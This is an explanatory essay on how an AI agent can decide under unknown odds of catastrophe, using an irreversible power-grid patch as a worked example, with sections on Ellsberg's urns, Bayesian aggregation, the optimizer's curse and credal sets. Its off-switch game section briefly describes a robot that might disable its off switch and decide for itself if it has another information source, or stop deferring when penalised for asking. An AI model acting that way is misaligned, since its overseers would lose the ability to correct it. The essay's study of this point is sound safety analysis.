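# How an AI agent should act when it does not know how likely a catastrophe is

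## What it means not to know the odds of a catastrophe

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its choice will lead to. Much of the theory assumes that the agent knows the odds, but an AI agent (software that carries out tasks by acting on other systems) often will not. It may be able to name a disaster that an action could cause, and even roughly estimate the damage, without having a trustworthy estimate of how probable the disaster is. Economists, statisticians and philosophers have worked on versions of this problem for about a century and still disagree about the answer.

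A probability distribution gives each possible outcome a number between 0 and 1, and the numbers add up to 1. The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its outcomes, each multiplied by its probability, so a bet that pays $100 if a fair coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails has an expected value of $50. An agent's prior consists of the probabilities it gives to rival theories before it sees some data, and its posterior consists of the probabilities it gives them afterwards. Economists speak of risk when the probabilities of the outcomes are known, as with a fair roulette wheel, and of ambiguity when they are unknown or only loosely bounded. Ambiguity is also called Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished it from risk in 1921.

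### Ellsberg's urns

The distinction between risk, where the probabilities are known, and uncertainty, where they are not, may not matter when making a choice. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved that a person whose preferences obey certain consistency rules, or axioms, behaves as though they had one definite probability for every event, even without statistics to base it on. If the axioms are right, people should make choices under uncertainty the same way they do under risk.

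In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), the American economist Daniel Ellsberg described choices that no single set of probabilities can explain. Urn I holds 100 balls, some red and some black, in a proportion the player does not know. Urn II holds exactly 50 of each. The player bets on a colour, draws a ball from one of the urns, and wins $100 if the ball is that colour. Most of the people Ellsberg asked did not care which colour they bet on within either urn, but they preferred to draw from Urn II whether the winning colour was red or black.

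No single probability for Urn I can produce both preferences. If the player's probability of red from Urn I is *r*, the probability of black is 1 − *r*. Preferring Urn II for red means *r* is below 0.5, but preferring it for black means 1 − *r* is below 0.5, so *r* is above 0.5.

Ellsberg's better-known example uses one urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. The player compares bet I with bet II, and then bet III with bet IV.

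| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black (0 to 60) | Yellow (the rest of the 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| II | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| III | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| IV | $0 | $100 | $100 |

People usually choose I over II and IV over III. The first choice requires red to be more probable than black. The second requires black or yellow to be more probable than red or yellow, and since yellow is in both, black must be more probable than red. This contradiction doesn't depend on the size of the prize. The choices also violate one of Savage's axioms, the sure-thing principle, which says that a choice between two actions should not depend on what happens in cases where both pay the same. Bets I and II both pay $0 on yellow, while III and IV both pay $100. The pairs are otherwise identical, yet people's preference reverses.

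Both favoured bets have known odds, one in three for bet I and two in three for bet IV. A preference for known odds, other things equal, is ambiguity aversion. It differs from risk aversion, which is a dislike of gambles even when the odds are known.

Ellsberg's evidence was informal. He put hypothetical questions to colleagues and seminar audiences, and some of them chose the other way or showed no conflict with the axioms. Later experiments have found the usual pattern many times. More tellingly, he reported that a number of thoughtful people, including Savage, kept their choices after seeing which axiom they had broken. This makes it hard to dismiss the choices as mistakes, though it does not show that they are wise.

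The urn example goes back at least to 1921, when the economist John Maynard Keynes compared an urn holding equal numbers of black and white balls with one whose proportions are unknown. He held that the probability of drawing white is one half in both cases, but that the argument for this figure has more "weight" in the first. By weight he meant the amount of relevant evidence behind a probability. New evidence can raise or lower the probability, but it always adds weight. Keynes was unsure whether weight should affect how people act. Ellsberg later found out that Knight had imagined much the same pair of urns and had concluded that a man who did not know the proportions would in practice have to act as if the chances were equal.

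Ellsberg thought that weight, or something close to it, does affect choice. He used "ambiguity" for a quality of a person's information that depends on its amount, its reliability and how far the sources agree. Someone with plenty of information can still face high ambiguity if the evidence conflicts. They may have a best estimate but be unable to confidently rule out other probability distributions. In the three-colour urn, the best estimate of the chance of drawing black might be one in three, but anything from zero to two in three is possible. A bet on red has the same expected value across that range, while a bet on black could be worthless or worth twice as much as the bet on red.

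Ellsberg also wrote out an argument between a defender of Savage and a cautious chooser. The defender objects that the best estimate already gives the bad possibilities their proper weight, so worrying about them again counts them twice. The cautious chooser replies that they would rely on the estimate if the stakes were small, but when the stakes are large they also want to know how bad their prospects could reasonably be. Ellsberg found neither argument decisive.

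### A change that cannot be undone

Suppose an AI agent maintains software for an electricity utility. It has a patch ready for the controllers that open and close circuit breakers across a region. The patch would save the utility some money, but it overwrites the old software and nobody can reverse it once it is live. If the patch goes wrong, the breakers fail to isolate a fault and the region loses power for weeks.

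The agent has three options. It can ACT by installing the patch, which brings a gain of 1 but a loss of 5,000 if disaster follows. It can ABSTAIN, which is worth 0. Or it can ASK, which lowers its payoff by 0.1. An engineer then inspects the controllers and tells the agent which of its models of the situation is right, and the agent chooses between ACT and ABSTAIN.

The agent considers three such models. Under model A, the controllers match the ones on the test bench, and the chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000,000. Under model B, some controllers run an older version that occasionally conflicts with the patch, and the chance is 1 in 10,000. Under model C, the utility's records are wrong and a backup system relies on the software that the patch removes, so the chance is 1 in 100. The agent gives models A, B and C weights of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01.

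If the chance of disaster is *p*, the expected value of ACT is 1 − 5,000*p*. Under model C, for instance, that is 1 − 50 = −49.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Chance of disaster if the agent acts | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Expected value of ACT | 0.995 | 0.5 | −49 |
| Value of ABSTAIN | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected value of ASK | 0.895 | 0.4 | −0.1 |

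The last row assumes that the agent, once it knows the model, takes whichever of ACT and ABSTAIN has the higher expected value. ACT breaks even at a blackout probability of 1 in 5,000, which lies between the probabilities in models B and C, so the agent would go ahead under A and B and hold back under C. The engineer cannot say whether the patch will cause a blackout, so some chance of disaster remains whenever the agent goes ahead.

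These figures measure value, so the 5,000 already reflects how bad a long blackout is compared with a small saving. Someone who thinks blackouts are worse than that should raise the number. Ambiguity aversion would be a further reason for caution, beyond what the 5,000 includes.

### Three kinds of doubt

The agent is unsure about several things at once, and they are easy to confuse. *Decision-making under model misspecification* (Ghirri, Marinacci and colleagues, 2026), a study of climate policy, distinguishes three kinds of uncertainty: risk (within a model), model ambiguity (across models) and model misspecification (about whether the models are adequate at all).

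If the engineer had already reported, the agent would face only risk. Suppose the report was that model C is right. The agent still would not know whether the patch would go through safely this time, but it would know that the odds were 99 in 100, just as a player drawing from Ellsberg's Urn II knows the odds of the draw.

Before the report, the agent faces ambiguity because it believes that model A, B or C is right but does not know which. Giving the models weights would remove the ambiguity only if the weights were well founded. If the utility had picked its controllers at random from a warehouse in which 90 per cent were type A, 9 per cent type B and 1 per cent type C, the agent could multiply each weight by that model's chance of disaster and add the results to get one reliable probability. It would then face risk rather than ambiguity. But if the 0.01 on model C is a guess that could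 as easily have been 0.001 or 0.05, the single probability is no more reliable than the guess. Ellsberg held that doubt about the quality of an estimate cannot be turned into another probability, because that would only change the estimate and leave the new one open to the same doubt. A strict follower of Savage would say that changing the estimate is all the agent can do. Most of the disagreement about how the agent should act comes from this dispute.

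Asking for the missing information removes the ambiguity but not the risk. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022), a paper on building AI agents that are sensitive to what they do not know, illustrates this with a box of marbles whose payoffs are hidden. Revealing some of the payoffs turns full ambiguity into a mixture of ambiguity and risk, and further information can leave only risk. To get this information, an agent first has to notice that it is missing.

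Misspecification is the possibility that A, B and C are all wrong. For example, someone may have tampered with the patch before it reached the agent, which none of the three models allows for. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Formenti, 2026) distinguishes this from ambiguity. A decision-maker who faces only ambiguity expects that enough further information would settle their beliefs on one of the models they already have, while one who fears misspecification does not. Asking the engineer "A, B or C?" is then much less help, because the answer does not reveal that the right model is D. The term is also used more loosely for an agent that has the true model on its list but gives it far too little weight.

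An agent can make some allowance for models it has not thought of. *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) starts from "structured" models, which have some scientific or practical reasoning behind them, as A, B and C do. It then adds "unstructured" models, which are other probability distributions without such reasoning. The further an unstructured model is from the nearest structured one, the less it counts. A model that put the chance of disaster slightly above model C's 1 in 100 would therefore count somewhat, and one that put it at one half would count very little. This allowance helps less if all the structured models are far from the truth.

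### Why catastrophes are the hard case

For most everyday actions, it matters little which model is right. If the worst loss from the patch were 5 instead of 5,000, ACT would be worth almost exactly 1 under models A and B and 0.95 under model C, so the agent could go ahead under any of them. Small differences in probability affect the decision when the possible loss is large. If that loss is 5,000, an error of 0.0002 in the probability of disaster changes the value of ACT by 1, which is as much as the agent stands to gain.

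Small probabilities also take the most experience to estimate. If the agent had records of 100 comparable patches, all of them harmless, its posterior weight on model C would fall from 0.01 to about 0.004, and the weights on A and B would hardly change. The agent would need far more records to tell A from B, because even under model B there is about a 37 per cent chance that 10,000 patches in a row cause no disaster. For a change that nobody has made before, there may be no comparable records.

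Symmetry can sometimes justify a probability without records. The faces of a well-made die are alike, so each can be given a probability of one in six without rolling it. The agent's models lack this symmetry. If the agent gave each of the three models a weight of one third because nothing favours any of them, model C would get one third. If it then noticed that model A came in two versions and counted them separately, C would drop to one quarter, although nothing about the controllers had changed. Formenti, following the economists Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler, argues that when neither frequencies nor real symmetry can justify a prior, any particular prior is to that extent arbitrary, and admitting this may be more rational than picking one for the sake of consistency.

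Knight seems to go too far in counting unique events and once-and-for-all decisions among the cases where numerical probabilities do not apply. Ellsberg points out that people can still use the known behaviour of dice to decide how to bet on a single throw. An irreversible disaster does, however, take away the chance to correct a bad estimate. An agent that misjudges a small, frequent loss will see the losses pile up and can revise its figures. The agent at the utility would learn that it had underrated model C from the blackout itself.

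### Four families of answer

Proposals for what the agent should do fall into four broad families.

The first is to combine the three models, by their weights, into a single probability of disaster and take the action with the highest expected value.

An agent can also keep a range of probabilities, called a credal set, and rank one action above another only if every probability in the range supports that ranking.

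Under a more pessimistic rule, maxmin expected utility, the agent calculates each action's lowest expected value across the range of probabilities and chooses the action for which that value is highest.

The last family sets a limit on the probability of harm. The agent rules out any action that would exceed this limit under at least one plausible distribution, then chooses the most valuable action that remains.

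## Using a single probability and maximising expected value

A Bayesian agent expresses all of its uncertainty as probabilities, including its doubt about which model is right, and revises them as evidence comes in. In the patch example, maximising expected value with the single probability that results leads the agent to ask the engineer before installing anything, so the method need not be reckless when the odds are unclear.

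### What Savage's axioms deliver

Savage described a choice in terms of states of the world, exactly one of which is true, and acts, which lead to some consequence in each state. His axioms restrict how an agent may rank the acts. The ranking must be complete, meaning that for any two acts, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. It must also be transitive, so an agent that prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water must prefer tea to water. Another axiom is the sure-thing principle, which the usual choices in Ellsberg's three-colour urn violate. A further axiom separates belief from taste. If an agent would rather bet on rain than on snow when the prize is $10, it must do the same when the prize is $1,000.

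By Savage's theorem, an agent whose ranking of acts obeys all the axioms has definite probabilities and a single scale of value, which economists call utility, and it ranks acts by their expected value on that scale. The probabilities are unique, and so is the scale once its zero point and unit are chosen. The agent doesn't have to calculate expected values. According to *Decision Theory*, an encyclopedia entry, rational decision makers "merely act as if they maximize subjective expected utility".

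The theorem does not determine which probabilities an agent should use. An agent could satisfy every axiom whether it gave model C a weight of one in a billion or one half. As Meacham and Weisberg argue in *Rejecting Representationalism*, the theorem also does not establish that anyone ought to maximise expected value. It applies to agents that obey the axioms, and people who keep their Ellsberg choices after seeing the sure-thing principle have rejected one of them. Much of the Bayesian case therefore depends on what happens to agents that break the axioms.

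### How three models become one number

The agent could take a weighted average of the expected value of ACT across the three models. Under each model, that value is 1 − 5,000*p*, where *p* is the chance of disaster. Because the formula is linear in *p*, the agent gets the same answer by averaging the probabilities with the same weights and applying the formula once.

| Model | Weight × chance of disaster | Share of the total |
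|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 × 0.000001 = 0.0000009 | 1% |
| B | 0.09 × 0.0001 = 0.000009 | 8% |
| C | 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 | 91% |
| Total | 0.00011 | 100% |

At a probability of 0.00011, ACT is worth 0.45. An agent that relied on model A alone, because it is the most likely, would value ACT at 0.995. Model C has a weight of only 1 per cent but accounts for about 91 per cent of the probability of disaster.

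Suppose a second patch, with the same gain and possible loss, had a long record of 11 disasters in every 100,000 installations. The agent would also value this patch at 0.45. An ambiguity-averse agent would prefer it to the first patch because its odds are well established. To a Bayesian, how well established the odds are matters only if the agent can learn something before it acts.

### Allowing for a flawed argument

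Unlikely models often dominate estimates of very small risks. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a safety report gives the probability of a catastrophe on the assumption that the report's own argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe, its full probability is

P(X) = P(X | sound) × P(sound) + P(X | unsound) × P(unsound)

where P(X | sound) is the probability of X if the argument is sound. Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it does. The possibility of a flaw then adds one in a million to the probability, so the total is about a thousand times the report's figure.

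The same formula applies to the patch. A test-bench report that put the chance of disaster at 1 in 1,000,000 would be correct under model A, which the agent gives a weight of 0.90. If the report is wrong, the chance of disaster is 0.00109, the weighted average under models B and C. The formula gives 0.90 × 0.000001 + 0.10 × 0.00109, which is again 0.00011, or about 110 times the figure in the report.

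Serious errors seem common enough to matter. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal were scrutinised as closely as the leading ones. They also describe the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, which yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8 because its designers had neglected the contribution of lithium-7. Another example is a safety argument for an American particle collider, which was that natural collisions had not destroyed the Earth. The argument did not account for the fact that observers would find themselves on a surviving planet even if most planets were destroyed. The collider had run for five years before two researchers corrected this. Their revised estimate of the risk was still tiny, but nobody had noticed the gap when the decision to go ahead was made.

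With error rates like these, an extremely low estimate provides little information. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider. Replacing that figure with 10⁻²⁰ would hardly change the total probability of disaster, since almost all of it comes from the chance that the argument behind the figure is wrong.

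Doubt raises these estimates because they start so close to zero that almost any alternative is higher. It would lower an estimate that started close to one. Ord and colleagues argue that this does not prohibit every action. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil is harmless, but not dropping it seems just as likely to end the world, so the two possibilities cancel out. The agent should likewise ask whether leaving the old software in place could cause a blackout. The example assumes that it could not, by setting ABSTAIN at 0.

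The probability of catastrophe if the argument is unsound is harder to estimate. Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what number to use. They recommend adding independent arguments, so that a disaster would require several mistakes, but some guess about the remaining risk is unavoidable.

### What an answer is worth

The engineer's answer changes the agent's choice only under model C, where the agent avoids an action worth −49. Model C has a probability of 0.01, so the answer adds 0.01 × 49 = 0.49 to the expected value before the fee. ASK is therefore worth 0.45 + 0.49 − 0.10 = 0.84, compared with 0.45 for ACT and 0 for ABSTAIN.

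The agent should ask the engineer, and it would give up as much as 0.49 to do so. It would install the patch with the long record straight away, because the engineer could tell it nothing useful about that one. An expected-value maximiser can therefore treat known and unknown odds very differently even if it has no dislike of unknown odds.

Free information never lowers a Bayesian agent's expected value, as calculated from the agent's own probabilities, because the agent can ignore what it learns and do what it would have done anyway. If something it might learn would change its choice, it can expect to gain.

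### The off-switch game

The same reasoning can give an AI system a motive to accept human control. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that wants to do what is best for a human but is unsure what the human wants. The robot can immediately take an action worth *U* to the human, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or press the off switch.

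A rational human who knows *U* allows the action if *U* is positive and stops it if *U* is negative. The robot's advantage from waiting, compared with the better of its other two options, is the smaller of two amounts:

- E[*U* | *U* > 0] × P(*U* > 0), the benefit it would lose by switching itself off
- E[−*U* | *U* < 0] × P(*U* < 0), the harm it would risk by going ahead regardless

Here E means expected value. Neither amount can be negative, so waiting is never worse than the alternatives, even if the robot is almost sure that the action is good. If the robot thinks that *U* could be either positive or negative, waiting is strictly better. With the patch's figures, the amounts are 0.94 and 0.49, and the smaller equals the value of the engineer's answer. The calculation is the same in both cases, although the engineer knows about controllers and the human in the game knows about preferences.

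The human has to be reasonably good at judging the action. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. If the robot's belief about *U* follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², they show that its incentive to wait is

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × P(C)

where π′ measures how steeply the human's chance of allowing the action rises with *U*, and P(C) is the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The robot has more reason to wait when it is less certain and when the human's decisions track *U* more closely. The engineer, too, could make mistakes. If the engineer wrongly approved and wrongly blocked the patch at the same rate, asking would still beat installing it outright as long as that rate was below about 27 per cent.

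In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, the game had the highest value when the robot was exactly as uncertain as the evidence warranted, so making a robot more uncertain is not always better. An overconfident robot was hard to correct, and an underconfident one was of limited use. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also assume that the human is the robot's only source of information. If the robot had another source, it might disable the switch, learn about *U* from that source, and then decide for itself.

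*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) relaxed some of the earlier assumptions by allowing for any pattern of beliefs and human irrationality, and showed that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon object that this version represents an irrational human as someone who tries to minimise their own utility, and that its robot never learns what the human wants.

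Benavoli and colleagues recast the problem as a signalling game, in which one player has private information and sends a message to the other. The human's message is a set of choices between pairs of options. The robot uses these choices to estimate the human's utility, then goes ahead with a new option, does nothing or defers to the human. Because the human can't always tell similar options apart, they sometimes choose the worse one. The robot therefore never gains by deferring if it is certain of its estimate, but it may gain if it is uncertain, depending on how uncertain it is and how often the human errs.

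They ran 1,000 simulations, each with 30 imperfect choices for the robot to learn from. A robot that kept only its best estimate of the human's utility never deferred, as their proof implies. Three other versions tracked their uncertainty with methods of varying accuracy, but made decisions fairly similar to one another's. A rough measure of uncertainty may therefore be good enough, at least in a small artificial problem like this one.

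They also found that a robot with no uncertainty will not defer even to a perfectly rational human if it is penalised for deferring. They conclude that people who want to stay in charge should not penalise a robot for asking. The agent with the patch would stop consulting the engineer if the penalty for asking were above 0.49.

### Choosing the best-looking option

If an agent compares many plans and chooses the one with the highest estimated value, it will tend to pick a plan that it has overrated. Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). Even if the estimate for each plan is right on average, the estimate for the chosen plan can be too high on average, because overestimating a plan makes the agent more likely to choose it.

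The size of the effect depends on how many options there are and how much they differ. Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) gives figures for three options whose estimates have a typical error (standard deviation) of 1. If the options are equally good, the one with the highest estimate falls short of that estimate by 0.85 on average. If their true values are 1 apart, the average shortfall is 0.54 (the original paper gave 0.22). If they are 3 apart, it is 0.07. With 30 equally good options, the shortfall is about 2, according to a textbook passage quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

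Suppose the agent drafts 30 versions of the patch, all actually worth −1. If its estimates have a typical error of 1, the best-looking version will appear to be worth about +1, and the agent will install it. An agent should therefore be more doubtful of its top-rated plan when it has searched through more plans.

The Bayesian remedy is to pull each estimate towards what the agent would have expected before making it, and to do so more strongly when the estimate is noisier. In the simplest case, in which true values and errors both follow normal distributions, the agent multiplies the estimate's distance from the prior average by

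α = 1 / (1 + (σ_error / σ_true)²)

where σ_error is the typical size of the errors and σ_true is the typical spread of the true values. *The best cause will disappoint you*, a blog post about choosing charities, tests this on simulated projects whose true effects average 0 lives saved, with a spread of 100. Well-studied projects have a typical error of 50, so α is 0.8. Speculative projects have a typical error of 200, so α is 0.2. A speculative estimate of 300 lives shrinks to 60, while a well-studied estimate of 100 shrinks only to 80 and overtakes it.

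Without the correction, a speculative project ranked first 93 per cent of the time and was usually the wrong choice. Ignoring speculative projects saved nearly twice as many lives on average. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, stresses that the curse inflates the estimate but does not mean that the decision is bad. That is reassuring when all the estimates are about equally reliable, but when some are much noisier, as in the charity simulation, the agent can also pick the wrong option.

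To make the correction, the agent must know how noisy its estimates are and what true values to expect. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025), who work on online experiments at Meta, warn in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* that Bayesian results depend on the choice of prior, arguably more so when an analyst has selected the winners. Their method adjusts the shrinkage for each experiment to reduce this dependence.

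### Whether ambiguity aversion is a mistake

Many people would prefer the patch with the long record even if they had no chance to learn more about the other one. If a single probability is all that matters, that preference is a mistake. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) argue in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* that it is a mistake. They use a test from the economists Gilboa and Schmeidler, under which a choice is rational if the person does not regret it after someone explains what it involves. The choices people make in Ellsberg's urn problem seem to pass, since thoughtful people stood by them. Al-Najjar and Weinstein reply that a single draw from an urn leaves out later decisions and new information, which are most of what the choices involve.

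One of their examples, put in terms of Ellsberg's three-colour urn, concerns money already spent. Before the draw, a player can pay a fee to receive $100 if the ball is yellow. Someone then tells the player whether it is yellow. If it is not, the player bets on red or black to win $100.

Without the fee, planning to bet on red is equivalent to Ellsberg's bet I and planning to bet on black to bet II, so a typical player plans to bet on red. With the fee, the same plans are equivalent to bets III and IV, so the player plans to bet on black. But by the time the player places the bet, yellow has been ruled out and the fee is gone either way. A player who sticks to the plan is therefore choosing between two otherwise identical bets on the basis of a past expense. A defender of Ellsberg's choices could answer that the player is comparing whole plans, and that after paying the fee only a bet on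 black completes a plan with known odds.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein add that ambiguity-averse people may avoid useful information, or change their beliefs for reasons other than evidence. They suspect that people learn to avoid unknown odds in ordinary life, where an opponent may have rigged them, and keep the habit in experiments where no one has rigged the odds. People do not always avoid unknown odds, however. In some experiments, most people prefer them when the bets involve losses instead of gains.

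A Bayesian can be suspicious when there is reason to be. *The Ellsberg paradox and money pumps* notes that avoiding unknown odds can be good Bayesian practice if the options on offer depend on facts the agent does not know. The agent at the utility may be in that position, since someone who had tampered with the patch would want it to look routine. It can allow for this by raising its probability of disaster, without needing a separate dislike of ambiguity.

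The published version of the criticism, *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature* (2009), drew replies from prominent economists, and *Decision theory under uncertainty* (Etner, Jeleva and Tallon, 2009) describes the debate as heated. The case for calling ambiguity aversion a bias is strongest for the urns, where nobody disputes the set-up and the stakes are small. It is weaker for the patch, because a critic can object to the agent's single probability without preferring known odds.

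### Where the weights come from

The critic's complaint may simply be that the agent made the number up. Writing in 1937 about the prospect of a European war and the price of copper in twenty years' time, Keynes held that "there is no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability whatever", in a passage that *Knightian Uncertainty from a Bayesian perspective* quotes. The weight of 0.01 on model C may be no better founded, and weights of 0.001 and 0.05 give very different results. (The table keeps the weights on A and B in a ratio of ten to one.)

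| Weight on model C | ACT | ASK | Best option | Best option if nobody is there to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.90 | 0.85 | ACT | ACT |
| 0.01 | 0.45 | 0.84 | ASK | ACT |
| 0.05 | −1.55 | 0.80 | ASK | ABSTAIN |

A Bayesian can reply that the agent still has to choose, even if it refuses to name a probability. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay on risks from AI, compares the problem with that of the engineers who gave warnings before the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, who also had no large statistical trials to rely on. The essay argues that probabilities in risk management are often imprecise and contested, and that people have to work with them whenever doing nothing is just one option among others.

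This is a good reason to use rough judgments, but it does not show that the agent must reduce them to one number. An agent that keeps a range of probabilities also has to choose, but it can use a different rule.

The more practical reply is to check whether the exact weight matters. If the engineer is available, asking is best for any weight on model C between about 0.002 and 0.89, so the agent doesn't need to defend 0.01 in particular. If the engineer is away, the choice switches from ACT to ABSTAIN at a weight of about 0.019, which is well within the range of plausible guesses. The objection is then a serious one, because a Bayesian agent will go ahead at 0.01 and hold back at 0.02 even if it has no good reason to favour either figure.

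### When the right model is missing

The agent's list of models may also be incomplete. A Bayesian would give some weight to a catch-all possibility, "none of the above", much as Ord and colleagues do for flawed arguments. Suppose the agent reserves a weight of 0.001 for model D, the tampered patch, and puts the chance of disaster under it at 1 in 10. ACT then has an expected value of −0.05, slightly worse than doing nothing.

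The expected value of ASK also falls, from 0.84 to 0.34, if the engineer checks only for A, B and C and would mistake D for A. If the chance of disaster under D were 1 in 2, the expected value of ASK would be −1.66, and the agent should leave the patch alone.

The single-probability approach can therefore partly handle a missing model, but only by relying on two more guesses, which may decide the outcome. A catch-all like "none of the above" is also hard to test, because it doesn't predict how often patches should fail until someone fills in the details. Model B does predict this, so a record of past patches is evidence for or against it.

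How cautious a Bayesian agent is depends on its prior. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left misspecification for future work. Their robot has no reason to wait if it is certain that the action is good, even if that certainty is unjustified. Likewise, an agent that gave no weight to model C or to tampering would expect to learn nothing useful from the engineer and would install the patch without asking.

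## Using a range of probabilities instead of one

An agent that has no good reason to give model C a weight of 0.01 rather than 0.02 can use a credal set, which contains every probability distribution that fits what the agent knows. Philosophers and statisticians call this approach imprecise probability. The agent avoids making up a number, but the approach often permits several actions, so the agent needs some other way to choose among them.

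### When the evidence does not support one number

The philosopher Isaac Levi, who defended credal sets from the 1970s onwards, distinguished two reasons why a person might be unable to state a probability. They may have a definite degree of belief but be unable to tell what it is, or they may know their own mind and conclude that the evidence does not support any particular figure. Levi was mainly interested in the second case, where he wrote that "making a numerically determinate judgement would be unwarranted and arbitrary" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*). Reflection cannot make up for the missing information, as Weirich argues in *Rational Choice Using Imprecise Probabilities and Utilities*.

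The statistician Peter Walley, whose 1991 book popularised the term "imprecise probability", understood probabilities as prices for bets. Suppose a ticket pays 1 if model C is right. A Bayesian agent that gives C a weight of 0.01 will buy the ticket for less than 0.01 and sell it for more, so it is willing to take one side of the bet at any price. An agent whose weights on C range from 0.001 to 0.05 will buy below 0.001 and sell above 0.05, but it can decline to do either at prices in between. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) argues that suspending judgement should involve being able to decline both sides in this way.

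James Joyce, another philosopher, argues that credal sets can represent what Keynes called the weight of evidence. For a coin that has landed heads in about half of 100 tosses, the credal set gives heads a probability of one half. For a coin nobody knows anything about, it includes every probability from 0 to 1. Bayesians would typically say one half for both coins. They reply that they still represent the difference, because one more toss would hardly change their estimate for the tested coin but could change their estimate for the unknown coin a lot. That is true, but it gives them no reason to prefer the tested coin for a single bet.

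A range can be wide because the evidence is scarce or because it conflicts, so its width does not reliably measure how much evidence there is.

Sometimes there is no obvious probability to start from. The philosopher Adam Elga, a critic of credal sets, imagines a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. It is hard to say how likely the next object is to be toothpaste. The chance that someone has tampered with the patch may be just as hard to estimate.

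### Lower and upper values

The lower probability of an event is the smallest probability that any member of the credal set gives it, and the upper probability is the largest. The lower and upper expectations of an action are its smallest and largest expected values across the set.

Suppose the agent at the utility considers every possible weighting of models A, B and C. If it installs the patch, the lower probability of disaster is 1 in 1,000,000 and the upper probability is 1 in 100. Expected value is linear in the weights, so the lowest and highest values come from putting all the weight on one model.

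| Action | Lower expectation | Upper expectation |
|---|---|---|
| ACT | −49 | 0.995 |
| ABSTAIN | 0 | 0 |
| ASK | −0.1 | 0.895 |

The intervals leave out some of what the agent believes. For example, they don't show that ACT and ASK do badly under the same model.

Levi also wanted the set to include every weighted average of two members, because each average is a possible way to settle the conflict between them. But averaging can lose a judgment that both members share, such as that two events are independent. Suppose two backup systems each have a one in three chance of failing under one member and a two in three chance under another, and the failures are independent under both. An equal average of the two members gives each system a one in two chance of failing, but puts the chance that both fail at 5/18, rather than the 1/4 it would be if the failures were independent.

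### Learning from evidence

When evidence arrives, the agent updates each member of the set by Bayes' rule and discards any member under which the evidence had probability zero. Suppose the weights on model C range from 0.001 to 0.05, with the weights on A and B always in a ratio of ten to one. After 100 comparable patches without a disaster, the range on C falls to about 0.0004 to 0.019, and after 200 it falls to about 0.0001 to 0.007. If the agent has nobody to ask, it cannot at first rank ACT against ABSTAIN, but after 200 harmless patches ACT is better at every weight in the range.

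An agent that admits every weighting can't learn in this way. A weight of 0 on C stays at 0, a weight of 1 stays at 1, and the weights in between still fill the whole range. Even after 1,000 harmless patches, a weight that started at about 0.99996 would only have fallen to one half. Philosophers call this belief inertia. Walley accepted it as a consequence of starting from complete ignorance and pointed out that only slightly narrower sets can lead to reasonable conclusions. The philosopher Susanna Rinard argues that complete ignorance of this kind is never a legitimate state of belief. Admitting every weighting is a useful extreme for comparing decision rules, but it would be a poor choice for a working agent.

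### Three rules for choosing

Maximising expected value requires one distribution, so an agent with a credal set needs a different rule. Three well-known ones rule out some actions and permit the rest:

- Interval dominance rules out an action if its upper expectation is below the lower expectation of some other action.
- Maximality rules out an action if some other action has a higher expected value under every distribution in the set.
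- E-admissibility permits an action only if it has the highest expected value under at least one distribution in the set.

If the agent admits every weighting, all three rules permit ACT, ABSTAIN and ASK. Interval dominance rules nothing out because the highest lower expectation in the table is 0, and no action's upper expectation is below that. Maximality rules nothing out either, because the actions rank ACT, ASK, ABSTAIN from best to worst under model A and in the reverse order under model C. All three actions are also E-admissible, because ACT is best if model A is certain, ABSTAIN is best if C is certain, and ASK is best at the original weights of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01.

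If the worst loss were 5 instead of 5,000, each rule would permit only ACT, even with every weighting admitted.

With a narrower set, the rules can disagree. If the weight on model C is between 0.0025 and 0.05, ACT is worth between −1.55 and 0.83, and ASK is worth between 0.80 and 0.85. The intervals overlap, so interval dominance permits both. But ASK is worth at least 0.02 more than ACT at every weight in the range, so maximality and E-admissibility permit only ASK.

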